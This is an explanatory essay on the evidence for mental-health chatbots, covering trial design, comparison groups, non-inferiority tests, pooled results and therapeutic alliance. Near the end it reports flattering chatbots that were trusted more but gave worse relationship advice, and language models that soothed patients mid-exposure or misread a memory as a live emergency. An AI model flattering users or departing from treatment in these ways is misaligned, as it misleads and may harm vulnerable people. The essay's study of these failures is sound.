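In a well-run drug trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is getting the real drug, which is called blinding. This is impossible with a waiting list, because people can tell whether they have a chatbot. Those who get one may feel hopeful, and those who don't may feel let down. Hope may make someone better, but it may also lead them to tick "several days" instead of "more than half the days" for the same low mood. A self-report questionnaire can't separate these effects.

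Expectations can affect how well even a drug works. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave people with social anxiety the antidepressant escitalopram but told some of them it was a placebo. These patients responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

Their own trial tested whether the same is true of AI. At the start, 74% of participants found the treatment more credible when they imagined getting feedback from a human, and only 14% when they imagined getting it from an AI. The researchers then told about half of the participants who got feedback where it really came from, and misled the rest. Those told it came from an AI did slightly better than those told it came from a human, by 0.73 points on a 68-point scale of social anxiety. If expectations mattered much, people who believed they had a human therapist should have done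 better.

But this is weak evidence that expectations don't matter. The confidence interval (−5.52 to 4.06) includes a moderate effect in either direction. The deception also only partly worked. When participants later rated the source of their feedback from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly human), even those told it was human gave an average of 46.5.

If the question is whether people feel better, researchers can reasonably leave the effect of expectation in, since people who download a chatbot at home also expect it to help, and an improvement due to hope is still an improvement. But if most of the improvement comes from hope, a workbook with equally good publicity might help as much with less risk, and the benefit may fade when chatbots stop being exciting. Researchers can at least ask people how much they expect to improve before telling them which group they are in.

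The researchers have expectations as well. Psychotherapy trials tend to find better results for whichever therapy the researchers prefer, a pattern known as allegiance. This is partly because researchers come to prefer therapies that work. But they may also train staff better for the therapy they prefer, choose a weak comparison or give more space to favourable results.

Researchers with an allegiance to a chatbot often have a financial stake in it. Employees of Woebot Health ran the trial of two Woebot versions described below, and the lead researcher in the largest trial in this section works for the company whose chatbot she tested. These ties don't make the results false, and developers are often the only people with both the product and a reason to pay for a trial. But Therabot's trial used a waiting list, left participants unblinded and was run by the developer, all of which can make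 a chatbot look more effective than it is.

### Usual care and self-help material

Usual care is whatever people would have got anyway, such as appointments with a family doctor, antidepressants or nothing at all. It suits a health service that wants to know whether adding a chatbot improves on what it already offers. Nobody has promised the comparison group anything, so its members have less reason to put off getting help. But usual care varies enormously, so a chatbot might clearly beat it where patients get a leaflet and add nothing where they see a nurse every fortnight.

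It also increasingly includes chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has an effect size of 0.3 compared with no chatbot, but 30% of the comparison group already use ChatGPT and benefit just as much. The measured effect falls to

0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21,

and the researchers need about twice as many participants to detect it. They can ask the comparison group what they used, but they can't simply throw out those who used a chatbot. People who go looking for one probably differ from those who don't, so removing them undoes some of the work of random assignment.

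The company that makes Limbic Care, a therapy app with a generative chatbot, ran a trial of it with 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. The researchers randomly assigned them to the app or to PDF workbooks with the same CBT exercises. Twelve people in the workbook group downloaded the app on their own, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

Comparing a chatbot with self-help material is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list, because both groups get something to do and some reason to hope. If the chatbot group still does better, reading good advice can't be the only reason. In the Limbic Care trial, the chatbot group did no better than the group given self-help workbooks. After six weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbooks, while GAD-7 scores had fallen by 2.70 and 3.46. People used the app for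 an average of 61 minutes and the workbooks for 16, so the trial gives another reason not to treat time spent as a benefit.

The company also reported that anxiety fell more among people who used the app's guided sessions more. Only 30% of users completed even one session, and they chose to do so. They may have been more motivated, or had problems that the sessions suited.

The Limbic Care trial can't show whether either the app or the workbooks helped. PHQ-9 scores in Therabot's waiting group fell by 2.63 points in four weeks, nearly as much as they fell in both Limbic Care groups in six weeks. The two trials had different participants, so this proves little, but it shows why a trial with self-help material may also need an untreated group.

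Woebot did better in an earlier trial of this kind. Students who used it for two weeks had fewer symptoms of depression than people who got a self-help e-book, with an effect size of 0.44, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. But if people never open the e-book, they are not much different from a waiting-list group. Researchers who compare chatbots with books should report how many people read the books.

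The course without feedback in the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues was a more demanding form of self-help, with nine weeks of exercises that included facing feared situations. Only 20 of the 44 people assigned to it gave final scores, compared with 96 of the 176 who got feedback. Feedback could have a moderate benefit or none. For now, good self-help material looks like a serious competitor to chatbots, and a workbook carries no risk of giving someone a dangerous reply.

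### Other chatbots

If a chatbot helps people more than a workbook does, the reason may simply be that they have something new that answers them. To test this, researchers can give the comparison group a neutral chatbot that is equally pleasant to talk to but lacks the supposed active ingredient. For instance, in the trial of AI advice covered later, the AI Security Institute had its comparison group talk to a chatbot about hobbies.

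A neutral chatbot is difficult to design. People will guess that a dull one is the sham and stop using it, but one that is enjoyable to talk to may ease loneliness or low mood and make the chatbot under test look less useful than it is. Giving a seriously depressed person a chatbot designed not to help is also ethically problematic, especially if it has to change the subject when they mention their depression.

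Researchers can replace the sham with a general-purpose assistant, which also makes the trial more relevant to people's real choices. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing each chatbot with the questionnaires shows whether that chatbot helps, while the difference between the two chatbots shows whether the therapy techniques add anything to ordinary conversation with ChatGPT.

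Comparing two chatbots takes many more participants than comparing a chatbot with nothing, because the difference is probably smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5, researchers need about 63 people per group; for an effect size of 0.2, they need about 392. With roughly 60 people per group, as in this pilot study, researchers could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between the two chatbots.

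An older rule-based chatbot is a good comparison for testing whether generative AI adds anything. It can have the same name, personality and exercises as the new one, so that only the technology differs. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Woebot this way in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. They gave 81 adults a version with generative elements and 79 a rule-based version for two weeks, without telling them which they had.

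The blinding seems to have worked. At the end of the trial, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, but only 34% of the rule-based group did. If participants had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so their guesses were no better than chance. Blinding is the main advantage of comparing two similar chatbots, because hope and disappointment should then affect both groups about equally.

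Campellone and colleagues found similar satisfaction in both groups. The generative version reflected people's problems back to them more accurately (98% compared with 69%, judged by users' replies). But the trial was too small and short to show which version helped people more, and it wasn't designed to compare changes in symptoms. The researchers also restricted the generative model, checking every user message before it reached the model and every reply before it reached the user. Because of these restrictions, and because the trial ran in October 2023, the results are a poor guide to open-ended conversation with a current model.

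### Human therapists

A comparison with therapists can show whether a chatbot could replace them, or at least whether someone choosing between the two should prefer the chatbot. People without access to therapy face a different choice, because their realistic alternatives to a chatbot are self-help or nothing. But the comparison with therapists matters to health services that might cut therapy because a chatbot is cheaper.

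*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial to make this comparison. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. After twelve weeks, students with Kai scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the waiting group and 2.17 points lower than the therapy group, after statistical adjustment, so Kai appeared to reduce anxiety more than therapy did.

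A second paper on the same trial gives the average scores for 977 students (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*).

| Average GAD-7 score | Start | 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

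Students with Kai improved by less than 1 point, while those in the other two groups got worse. The gap between Kai and the waiting list is

0.91 + 1.16 = 2.07 points,

and 56% of it comes from the waiting group's decline. The effect size is about 0.4. Much of Kai's benefit may therefore have been buffering, as in the Flourish trial.

Distressed people on a waiting list usually improve somewhat, as those in the Therabot trial did. In the Kai trial, 110 students on the waiting list started with a score of 10 or more, and only 8 of them had dropped below 10 after twelve weeks. Most likely, they were living through an unusually bad time. The trial began in April 2025, and Israel and Iran were at war for twelve days that June. Shoshani said that national stress had probably influenced the results (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). All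 three groups lived through the same months, so the comparison remains fair. But Kai's advantage might be smaller in a calmer year, when fewer people get worse.

It is harder to explain why group therapy did no better than waiting. The students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, and the psychologists covered more than 90% of the planned material. At 90 minutes a session, the students got about 15 hours of therapy, close to the roughly 16 hours that Kai's users averaged over twelve weeks (82 minutes a week).

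The size of the groups is a more plausible reason. Each had about 20 students, so an equal share of a session would be four and a half minutes per person. The psychologists also followed a partly fixed programme, while Kai adapted to each student and was available whenever they felt anxious. There is little sign that group therapy helped some students and harmed others, which the average would not show. Scores varied about as much after group therapy as on the waiting list, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 5.3.

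Group therapy reduced depression by 1.25 points more than waiting did, and Kai had no clear advantage over it on that measure. Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but group therapy didn't work for anxiety in this trial. The result therefore doesn't show that Kai is better than therapy in general, which Harrer and colleagues found to have an average effect size of 0.86 for generalised anxiety. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative about Kai, even though it is the weaker kind of comparison.

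Kai flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them and could contact the student. As with Therabot, the results therefore apply to a chatbot with clinicians on call.

Dolan notes that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. The trial had some protection against bias. An assistant with no link to the company randomly assigned participants to groups, and the people who analysed the data didn't know which group was which. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the university researchers paid for the trial themselves.

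But the registration dates from 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, so it offers less protection than one filed in advance. It also lists six primary outcomes, including substance use, while the main paper's abstract lists only the other five. It specifies blinding only for outcome assessors, but the students rated their own symptoms and knew what they had received.

Students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. The researchers had predicted this in the registration, partly reasoning that people who feel better need less therapy. This is good news if a student's anxiety has lifted, and it frees a place for someone else. But students who are still unwell could miss out on treatment that would have worked better. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure willingness to seek therapy among students who still had high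 scores at the end, then check who got help.

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), a smaller trial, compared CBT from an AI, CBT from a peer counsellor and no intervention in young adults. Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, by 3.57 GAD-7 points with the counsellor, but neither did significantly better than the group with no intervention. The counsellor's advantage became significant when the researchers left out the three participants who dropped out. Since excluding so few people changed the result, the trial isn't strong evidence either way.

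### Showing that a chatbot is no worse

Companies will often want to claim that a chatbot is about as good as a therapist. Researchers can test this claim with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept. They conclude that the chatbot is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below that margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will usually find none between almost any two treatments.

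Hlynsson and colleagues tested AI feedback in this way. Their margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on their scale of social anxiety. People with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, well within the margin. But the confidence interval ran from −3.62 to 5.91, so the true disadvantage could have exceeded the margin. The AI feedback therefore failed the test, although the result doesn't show that it was worse.

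More participants might have given a clear result. If two treatments are equally good, a trial with this margin needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% probability of showing non-inferiority, even if nobody drops out. Hlynsson and colleagues stopped their trial early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants, so they had 88 per group, and only 48 in each group gave final scores. A licensed psychologist also read every AI message before it was sent. The psychologist never changed one, but a finding of non-inferiority would still have applied only to supervised AI.

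The choice of margin matters as much as the number of participants. Suppose therapy beats no treatment by 0.5 standard deviations. A chatbot that is 0.3 worse than therapy keeps only 0.2 of that benefit, or 40%, and most patients would not consider it about as good as therapy. The problem gets worse if researchers base the margin on trials that compared therapy with a waiting list. They might believe that therapy has an effect size of 0.8 and that a loss of 0.3 is tolerable, when much of the 0.8 came from using a waiting list as the comparison.

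Whether a smaller benefit is acceptable also depends on what people gain in return. Someone facing a year's wait for a therapist might sensibly accept a chatbot that is somewhat worse but available tonight, while someone who already has a good therapist has little reason to switch.

A chatbot can also pass a non-inferiority test because the therapy failed. If the therapist's patients do no better than untreated people, an equally ineffective chatbot is non-inferior to therapy. By the 0.30 margin, Kai would have passed easily against group therapy for both anxiety and depression. Group therapy beat the waiting list for depression but not for anxiety, so the depression result is informative, but the anxiety result provides almost no evidence of how Kai compares with effective therapy. The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues has the same problem, since people who received human or AI feedback did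 no better than people who received none.

Careless trials are more likely to find non-inferiority. If half of each group never uses its treatment, an intention-to-treat analysis will make the groups look more alike. This helps prevent researchers from wrongly concluding that a chatbot works, but makes them more likely to wrongly conclude that it is no worse than another treatment. Researchers testing for non-inferiority should therefore also compare the people who used their treatment as planned, although these groups are no longer randomly assigned.

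Some claims of non-inferiority don't meet these standards at all. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group for depression, but notes that the trial reported no significance testing.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis pools many trials, so it could in principle show how much the effect shrinks as the comparison gets tougher. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots, including those of Therabot and Limbic Care. The average effect size for problems such as depression, anxiety and stress was 0.30, with a confidence interval from just above 0 to 0.59.

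The trials' results varied widely. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to enormous benefit. The range is this wide partly because they combined trials of very different uses of chatbots, from therapy for depression to easing students' nerves about speaking English and patients' nerves before surgery. Readers therefore can't use the average to predict the effect of a particular chatbot.

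Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the comparison group mattered. Effects were 0.20 larger in trials where the comparison group got nothing than in trials where it got something, but this difference was not statistically significant. Because there were so few trials, the confidence interval is wide (roughly −0.45 to 0.85), and waiting lists could account for all of the average effect or none of it. The researchers also grouped routine care, educational material and books together as active comparisons, although some of these may do little more than a waiting list. They left out trials that compared one chatbot with another, so their average can't show whether generative chatbots work better than older ones.

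Zhang and colleagues also judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias, and rated five at high risk. They estimated that trials with clearly favourable results were about 3.5 times more likely than the rest to end up in the analysis. Their correction for this raised the average instead of lowering it, which mostly shows that such corrections can do little with 14 trials.

Other meta-analyses give similar figures for depression. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026) put the average effect of CBT chatbots at 0.36, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) put it at 0.40. Results for anxiety are less consistent. The second meta-analysis found an effect of only 0.03 across eight trials with 1,161 participants, and its confidence interval rules out a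 benefit of more than about 0.15. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects on anxiety in the Therabot trial, though most of the chatbots in such analyses are older and simpler than Therabot.

Pooling trials can also obscure what the chatbots were compared with. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, which found an effect of 0.26 for depression and described it as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. Five of the trials compared chatbots with waiting lists, two with no treatment, two with usual care and most of the others with books or information. None compared a chatbot with a therapist, apart from any therapy that some people received as part of usual care.

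## Whether a bond with the chatbot counts as evidence

Some chatbot trials measure how understood and supported people feel by the chatbot, as well as their symptoms. Psychotherapy researchers measure something similar, called the therapeutic alliance: the bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks that should achieve them. The makers of Woebot and Wysa have published high alliance scores for their chatbots. Whether such scores are evidence that a chatbot helps depends on what makes therapy work, which psychologists have argued about since the 1930s.

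### Common factors and specific techniques

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that very different therapies seemed to work about equally well, and suggested that they worked because of what they had in common. He compared this to the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, after which the Dodo declares that everybody has won and all must have prizes. In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed trials that compared therapies with each other and found mostly ties. Psychologists call this claim of equal effects the dodo bird verdict.

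The shared features, or common factors, include the alliance, the therapist's empathy and the client's expectation of getting better. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes the most developed version of this view, the psychologist Bruce Wampold's. He holds that therapy helps through a real relationship with a caring person, the hope that comes from having an explanation and a plan, and techniques. He thinks techniques work by giving people hope and getting them to do healthy things, not by each repairing a particular fault.

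The best argument for this view is that therapy still works with most of the techniques removed. In nondirective supportive therapy, the therapist mainly listens and offers empathy. Researchers often use it as a comparison without specific techniques, but Harrer and colleagues note that it can treat depression effectively, though often less so than other therapies. In 16 comparisons that Cuijpers and colleagues cite, CBT beat supportive therapy for depression by an effect size of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

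But two therapies can work equally well for different reasons, just as people can lose weight by eating less or by cycling to work. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, so an improvement in any of these may spread to the rest. Many of the trials that found no difference between therapies may also have been too small to detect one. Cuijpers and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 548 patients to detect a difference of 0.24 between two therapies for depression, which is roughly the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The 46 trials comparing CBT with other therapies had an average of 52 patients each.

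The case for specific techniques is strongest for particular disorders. CBT focused on the traumatic memory beat other therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by 0.48, and CBT beat other therapies for eating disorders by 0.31. For psychotic disorders, befriending (roughly, friendly conversation) did worse than other therapies by 0.37. Techniques can also work with hardly any relationship. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, an online CBT course worked well even without feedback, although participants could still draw hope from it.

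Supporters of common factors reply that many of the losing therapies were never serious treatments, and that researchers tend to find in favour of the therapy they prefer. These objections probably explain some of the differences, but they are harder to apply to trials of two established treatments. Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, in which patients recall a trauma while following a moving object with their eyes, beat CBT for PTSD by 0.43, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.86, so the true difference could be tiny.

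Component trials test techniques more directly. Researchers compare a full therapy with a version that lacks one part, or an existing therapy with a version that adds one. An early meta-analysis of 27 such studies found no significant differences. A larger meta-analysis of 66 studies found no significant loss from removing a part but a small gain from adding one. A third, of 16 depression studies, found that full therapies did better than reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21.

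These results are inconclusive, because nearly all the trials were far too small and only one of the 16 depression studies had a low risk of bias. Pooling the trials can also hide an effective technique. If one technique in six has an effect of 0.6 and the other five have none, the average effect is only 0.1.

In a popular 1992 pie chart, common factors account for 30% of patients' improvement and specific techniques for 15%. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these figures are rough impressions with no empirical basis. They conclude that nobody has shown either common factors or specific techniques to cause recovery, though they think both probably contribute. Laska (2014) defends the common-factors view but wants to combine the two. Therabot's developers also aimed for both, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

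High alliance and empathy scores are evidence that a chatbot works if common factors produce most of therapy's benefit, because the scores then measure an active ingredient. If techniques produce most of the benefit, it matters more whether the chatbot can get a man who is afraid of dogs to approach one and keep him from leaving too early. He might recover even if he finds the chatbot cold.

Even on the common-factors view, alliance scores are weak evidence. Across more than 200 studies of human therapy, alliance accounted for 7.5% of the variation in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. If improvements on the PHQ-9 have a standard deviation of 6 points, a client whose alliance score is one standard deviation above average improves by about

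0.27 × 6 ≈ 1.6 points

more than the average client. That is the benefit of a much stronger alliance if the entire correlation is causal.

### What an alliance score means for software

The most common measure of alliance in chatbot studies is the short version of the Working Alliance Inventory. It has 12 statements, four each about the bond, the goals and the tasks, and people rate each from 1 to 5. For chatbots, researchers usually just replace the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) reports results from this adapted version for 36,070 users of Woebot, which then followed scripts. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) does the same for 1,205 users who had symptoms of depression or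 anxiety.

| Statement | Part | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| We respect each other | Bond | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| I believe it likes me | Bond | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| We agree on what is important for me to work on | Goal | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| I am clearer as to how I might be able to change | Task | 2.53 | 2.92 |

Users gave the highest ratings to statements that seem to require a person and the lowest to a statement about practical progress. Average bond scores were 3.84 for Woebot and 3.98 for Wysa, while task scores were 2.99 and 3.33. This gap may simply be because people answered within five days of starting, before they had time to make much progress.

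Some people think these scores record an illusion, because a bond requires someone who cares. Their best argument is that a client who says "I believe my therapist likes me" can be right, but Woebot's scripts can't like anybody. Wampold's theory partly supports them, because his "real relationship" requires both sides to be genuine and to see each other as they are. A user who believes that a script appreciates her doesn't have one. Care also has practical consequences. A therapist who cares about a client may phone her when she misses two appointments, whereas a chatbot will do this only if its makers have arranged it.

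The reply is that people can benefit from feeling understood even if they are wrong about who understands them. Clients can also be wrong about human therapists, who may be bored and hide it well. Many users also know they are talking to a machine. Woebot presented itself as a robot, and its scripts reminded people of this. One Wysa user wrote "You're the only person that helps me", but another remarked that the chatbot could not compute all human emotions. People can find comfort in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, much as they can in a diary.

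This is a good reply if the aim is to relieve distress, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures the same thing for software as for people. Someone who gives 4 out of 5 to "Woebot and I respect each other" may believe it, be playing along, or just mean that the app is polite. Researchers could find out which by interviewing users about their answers.

Researchers can also change the statements in a questionnaire. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* used statements about whether people felt the agent understood their concerns and whether the conversation felt collaborative. These make more sense for software, but researchers can't compare the scores directly with those for human therapists.

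Such comparisons are already shaky. Woebot's and Wysa's makers compared the chatbots' bond scores with averages of 4.0 from 88 outpatients in individual therapy and 3.8 from 26 people in group therapy for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. The usual threshold for a "high" score, 3.45, comes from the same tinnitus study, and *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* also applies it to a newer chatbot called Clare.

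People who liked the chatbots were probably more likely to answer. About 20% of eligible Woebot users completed the questionnaires in time. Wysa's maker invited 67,215 new users, of whom 1,205 agreed, answered and had enough symptoms to qualify. The chatbots also asked the questions themselves. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating, so some of the respect users expressed for Woebot may have been politeness.

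Reviews can make this evidence look broader than it is. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports average scores of 3.36 overall and 3.80 for the bond among users of conversational agents. These match the figures in the abstract of the Woebot study, which the company's employees carried out without a comparison group.

### Alliance in the Therabot and Kai trials

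Therabot's users gave it an average of about 3.6 on the Working Alliance Inventory (Im and Woo, 2025, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*). This is slightly below the benchmark of about 3.8 for human therapy in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*. Pat, the parenting chatbot in that study, scored 4.04 after twelve weeks. This doesn't show that Pat is better than a therapist, because Pat's users and the people in human therapy wanted help with different problems.

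Of the 14 studies that Im and Woo reviewed, only one other reported alliance. It tested XiaoE, a chatbot for Chinese students. XiaoE reduced depression more than an e-book or a generic chatbot did, and it scored higher on alliance. Supporters of common factors would expect this result. But XiaoE also taught CBT techniques, which could explain the improvement, and feeling better could explain the higher alliance.

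In the Kai trial, researchers measured alliance with 15 statements about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from a scale for rating counsellors. These scores aren't comparable with Therabot's 3.6, and they don't cover agreement on goals and tasks. Dolan reports that students rated Kai as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the therapy groups. Yet Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, a difference these ratings would not have predicted.

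Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, also examined whether students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai did better. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw arrows between measurements to show what they think influences what, then estimate the strength of each arrow. The abstract reports that alliance was associated with engagement (0.31) and with symptom improvement (−0.58, where a negative number means fewer symptoms). ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which the −0.58 runs from engagement to symptoms. The path from alliance to symptoms is then

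0.31 × (−0.58) ≈ −0.18.

So we would expect a student whose alliance score was one standard deviation higher to have symptoms 0.18 standard deviations lower, through using Kai more. If the GAD-7 scores have a standard deviation of 5, that is 0.9 points. This is much weaker than −0.58 suggests, and ReachMD's version is more likely to be right because it also reports the indirect path of −0.18.

Neither number shows that the alliance caused anything. The trial randomly assigned students to Kai, but not to a strong or weak bond with it, so students who formed stronger bonds may have differed from the others to begin with.

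Early improvement can raise alliance. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot that does nothing. Half of them have exams that end in the first week, and their anxiety falls by 6 points. The other half don't improve. Later, 70 of the 100 people who feel better report a strong bond, compared with 40 of the 100 who don't. The average improvements are then

strong bond: (70 × 6) / 110 ≈ 3.8 points

weak bond: (30 × 6) / 90 = 2.0 points.

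People with a strong bond improved almost twice as much, although neither the chatbot nor the bond had any effect.

Engagement has the same problem. A student may keep up with her exercises because she already feels well enough to do them. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of chatbot users, alliance also correlated modestly with how often people used a chatbot (0.26), and the researchers drew no conclusion about which caused which.

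The students also rated both Kai and their own symptoms. Someone in a good mood may rate both more favorably, and someone who trusts people easily may bond with a chatbot and recover faster. A clinician's assessment of symptoms would remove some of this overlap.

Measuring alliance repeatedly can show whether it changes before symptoms do. Cuijpers and colleagues describe studies of human therapy in which a stronger alliance came before a fall in symptoms. This is better evidence than a single correlation, though something else could still have caused both. Repeated measurement also requires participants to keep responding, and about 35% of each group in the Kai trial had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

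*Anna vs. Judith* measured participants' alliance with two AI therapists every week. One used CBT and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which explores unconscious feelings and past relationships. Average alliance scores started at about 22 for both and rose to about 25 in four weeks. Yet neither therapy did significantly better than the waiting list on the GAD-7, a questionnaire about general anxiety. The participants had social anxiety, which the GAD-7 doesn't specifically measure, but the result still shows that people can report a good alliance without a clear benefit to their general anxiety.

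### When alliance could stand in for benefit

Using alliance after a week as a stand-in for symptoms could mislead researchers, although it is much cheaper than following symptoms for months. Stand-in outcomes have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often.

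A correlation between alliance and recovery is therefore not enough. For alliance to stand in for benefit, a chatbot that produces a stronger alliance than another must also reliably produce a larger improvement in symptoms. Cuijpers and colleagues set out four conditions for showing that a factor statistically accounts for a treatment's effect. Applied to a trial of chatbots A and B, they are:

- People with A improve more than people with B.
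- Alliance also rises more with A than with B.
- Among people with A, those whose alliance rises more also improve more.
- A's advantage shrinks or disappears once the analysis adjusts for alliance.

Suppose A beats B by 3 points on the PHQ-9. If the gap falls to 0.3 points after adjusting for alliance, alliance accounts for 90% of A's advantage and might be a useful stand-in for the PHQ-9. If the gap falls only to 2.4 points, alliance accounts for 20%, and a researcher who measured only alliance would miss most of A's advantage.

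Meeting these conditions still doesn't prove that alliance causes symptoms to improve. Alliance also has to change before symptoms do, larger changes in alliance should bring larger improvements, and an experiment that changes alliance should change symptoms too. Researchers would need to see the same relationship across many trials before using alliance in place of symptoms to judge new chatbots. Trials that compare a chatbot only with a waiting list can't provide this evidence, because people on the waiting list have no alliance with the chatbot to measure.

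No chatbot has passed this test, and there are warning signs. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a flattering chatbot more and were less willing to repair their relationships after talking to it. Trust is only part of alliance, but these experiments show that making a chatbot more likeable can make its advice worse. A strong bond may also be an early sign of dependence, which a later section covers.

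Wysa has high alliance scores, but *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* found no clear benefit in a trial with patients waiting for therapy from the National Health Service in London. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But only 76 people took part, 30 of them were lost to follow-up, and the alliance scores came from a different group of users.

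### Whether chatbots deliver the techniques

If techniques matter most, researchers should check whether chatbots deliver them properly. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues did this for two treatments in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (April 2026). One was prolonged exposure, a PTSD treatment in which patients retell a traumatic memory in detail until it becomes less overwhelming. Therapists avoid soothing patients during the retelling, because patients are meant to learn that they can bear the distress.

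The researchers took 250 moments from AI-written therapy conversations and had four language models write the therapist's next reply. Three other models scored the replies from 0 to 1. The results below cover the 175 moments when the patient's mental state seemed to be getting worse.

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Followed the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.36 |
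| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.23 |

In one example, a patient relived a car crash, frozen and facing oncoming traffic. In the model reply, a system trained on the treatment asked only for a distress rating, so that the patient would stay with the memory. Qwen instead told the patient they were safe in the room and suggested slow breathing. Gemini sometimes mistook a memory for a present emergency, and told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the authorities' instructions at the scene.

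These models would score well on empathy and badly on technique, so whether a chatbot passes can depend on whether it is tested on common factors or on techniques. The judges seem to have differed over this too. Opus 4.6 gave replies an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Suhas and colleagues read the disagreements and found that Opus marked down replies that interrupted the exposure, while GPT-5.4 scored them as ordinary supportive conversation.

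The second treatment was a CBT exercise in which the therapist questions an unhelpful thought and offers a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 of these exercises, scoring 0.93 to 0.96 overall. The researchers then added a sentence about distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises. Qwen and Gemini still scored 0.95, but Sonnet fell to 0.84 and GPT-OSS to 0.74. GPT-OSS left some exercises unfinished. Sonnet usually completed them but lost marks for adding a question about the person's safety.

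Marking Sonnet down for this is questionable. A human therapist whose client mentioned thoughts of self-harm would normally ask about them before or after the exercise, and would be negligent to ignore them.

The study shows that warm replies can depart from a treatment, but not that this harms people. It had no patients, and no human clinicians scored the replies. Telling someone that they are safe may be a mistake in the middle of exposure therapy but sensible when they are alone with a flashback at night. The sharp fall in scores at the highest level of risk is based on only six scenarios, and the paper gives two figures for Sonnet's therapeutic appropriateness at that level, 0.72 and 0.33.

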